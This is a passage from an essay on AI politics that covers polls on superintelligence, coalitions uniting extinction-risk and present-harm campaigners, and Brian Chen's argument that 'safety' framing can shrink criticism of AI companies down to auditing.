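In the organisers' poll of 1,004 likely American voters, 69 percent favoured prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe, and 73 percent favoured protecting children from manipulative AI. Asked to choose between keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, and fast, lightly regulated AI, 80 percent chose to keep humans in charge, but the question's wording made that result predictable.

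Some campaign groups now work with both communities. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a public petition supporting the declaration, complains about spying, addicted children, energy bills and billionaires, and says that AI should enrich humanity, "not wipe us out". Ekō also signed the AI Now Institute's People's AI Action Plan, alongside Friends of the Earth and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is a co-founder of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organisations that promises AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair".

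The People's AI Assembly, held in New York on 19 October 2026, began with corporate power instead. The AI Now Institute and More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers labour issues, hosted it. According to coverage collected on the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, the crowd spilled onto the balconies to hear New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, the former antitrust chief Lina Khan, and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein. None of them is best known for warning about extinction, though in 2023 Khan put the chance of an AI catastrophe at perhaps 15 percent.

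Mamdani argued that the rapid spread of AI isn't inevitable, and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. People who fear extinction from AI might like this too, because developers need data centres to train more powerful models. But if companies build the same data centres in another state, New Yorkers will avoid the noise and higher electricity bills, while the risk of extinction will stay about the same.

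A week after the assembly, Kate Brennan of AI Now took part in a *New York Times* discussion about what rules AI companies should follow. The AI Now Institute says she steered the conversation away from "abstract risk" and towards harms done by companies willing to "gamble with our lives and our economy". Coxon, whose resignation over the risk of extinction began the autumn's argument, had accused the companies of nearly the same thing. Brennan and Coxon have different harms in mind, but either could ask a legislator to make the companies pay for the harm they cause.

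It is hard to say who refused to join these efforts. The declaration's organisers publish only the names of people who signed, and a missing name may only mean that nobody asked that person. But one critic had already argued in 2023 that people who care about present harms should stay out of a broad alliance formed in the name of safety.

### When criticism turns into auditing

On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Many people who worried about present harms were pleased, but Brian Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was not. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) agrees that AI should be safe, but fears that critics who accept safety as their goal will lose the ability to ask for anything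 else.

Chen takes his example from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's book *The First Civil Right*. In the 1940s the Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and described this as a right to safety from "lawless" violence. Murakawa argues that the phrase made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers set out to modernise the police and make their procedures fairer, and in her view this helped fill America's prisons. Chen expects something similar with AI. People who object to companies taking data and weakening workers may be left only to check whether the companies do it properly.

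Suppose a warehouse uses AI to time its workers' every movement. Auditors could pass the software as accurate, secure and equally strict with everyone, even though the workers had lost power to their employer.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety supports Chen more than they may have intended. To show that it doesn't cover everything, they say that questions about power and legitimacy aren't naturally about reducing harm, and that accountability is mainly about justice for people AI has harmed. Much of the work on these topics would therefore fall outside AI safety, even on their wide definition. Other fields could continue it, but then a single agenda for AI safety would leave out what Chen cares about most.

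Chen is too pessimistic about auditing. Obermeyer's team used a technical audit to get a manufacturer to change its product. But in New York City, few employers posted the audits required for hiring software, which shows how easily auditing can become a formality. The difference probably depends less on the word "safety" than on whether anybody can force a company to act on the results.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* goes well beyond auditing, with principles against monopolies, bailouts and corporate influence over regulation, but these are among its vaguest. It says that AI monopolies "must be avoided" without saying who should break up which company. A legislator could turn its demand for off-switches or chatbot testing into a bill fairly quickly, so if the coalition succeeds, it will probably win those measures first. It is unclear whether the new allies of Whittaker and the unions would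 then keep campaigning for the other principles.
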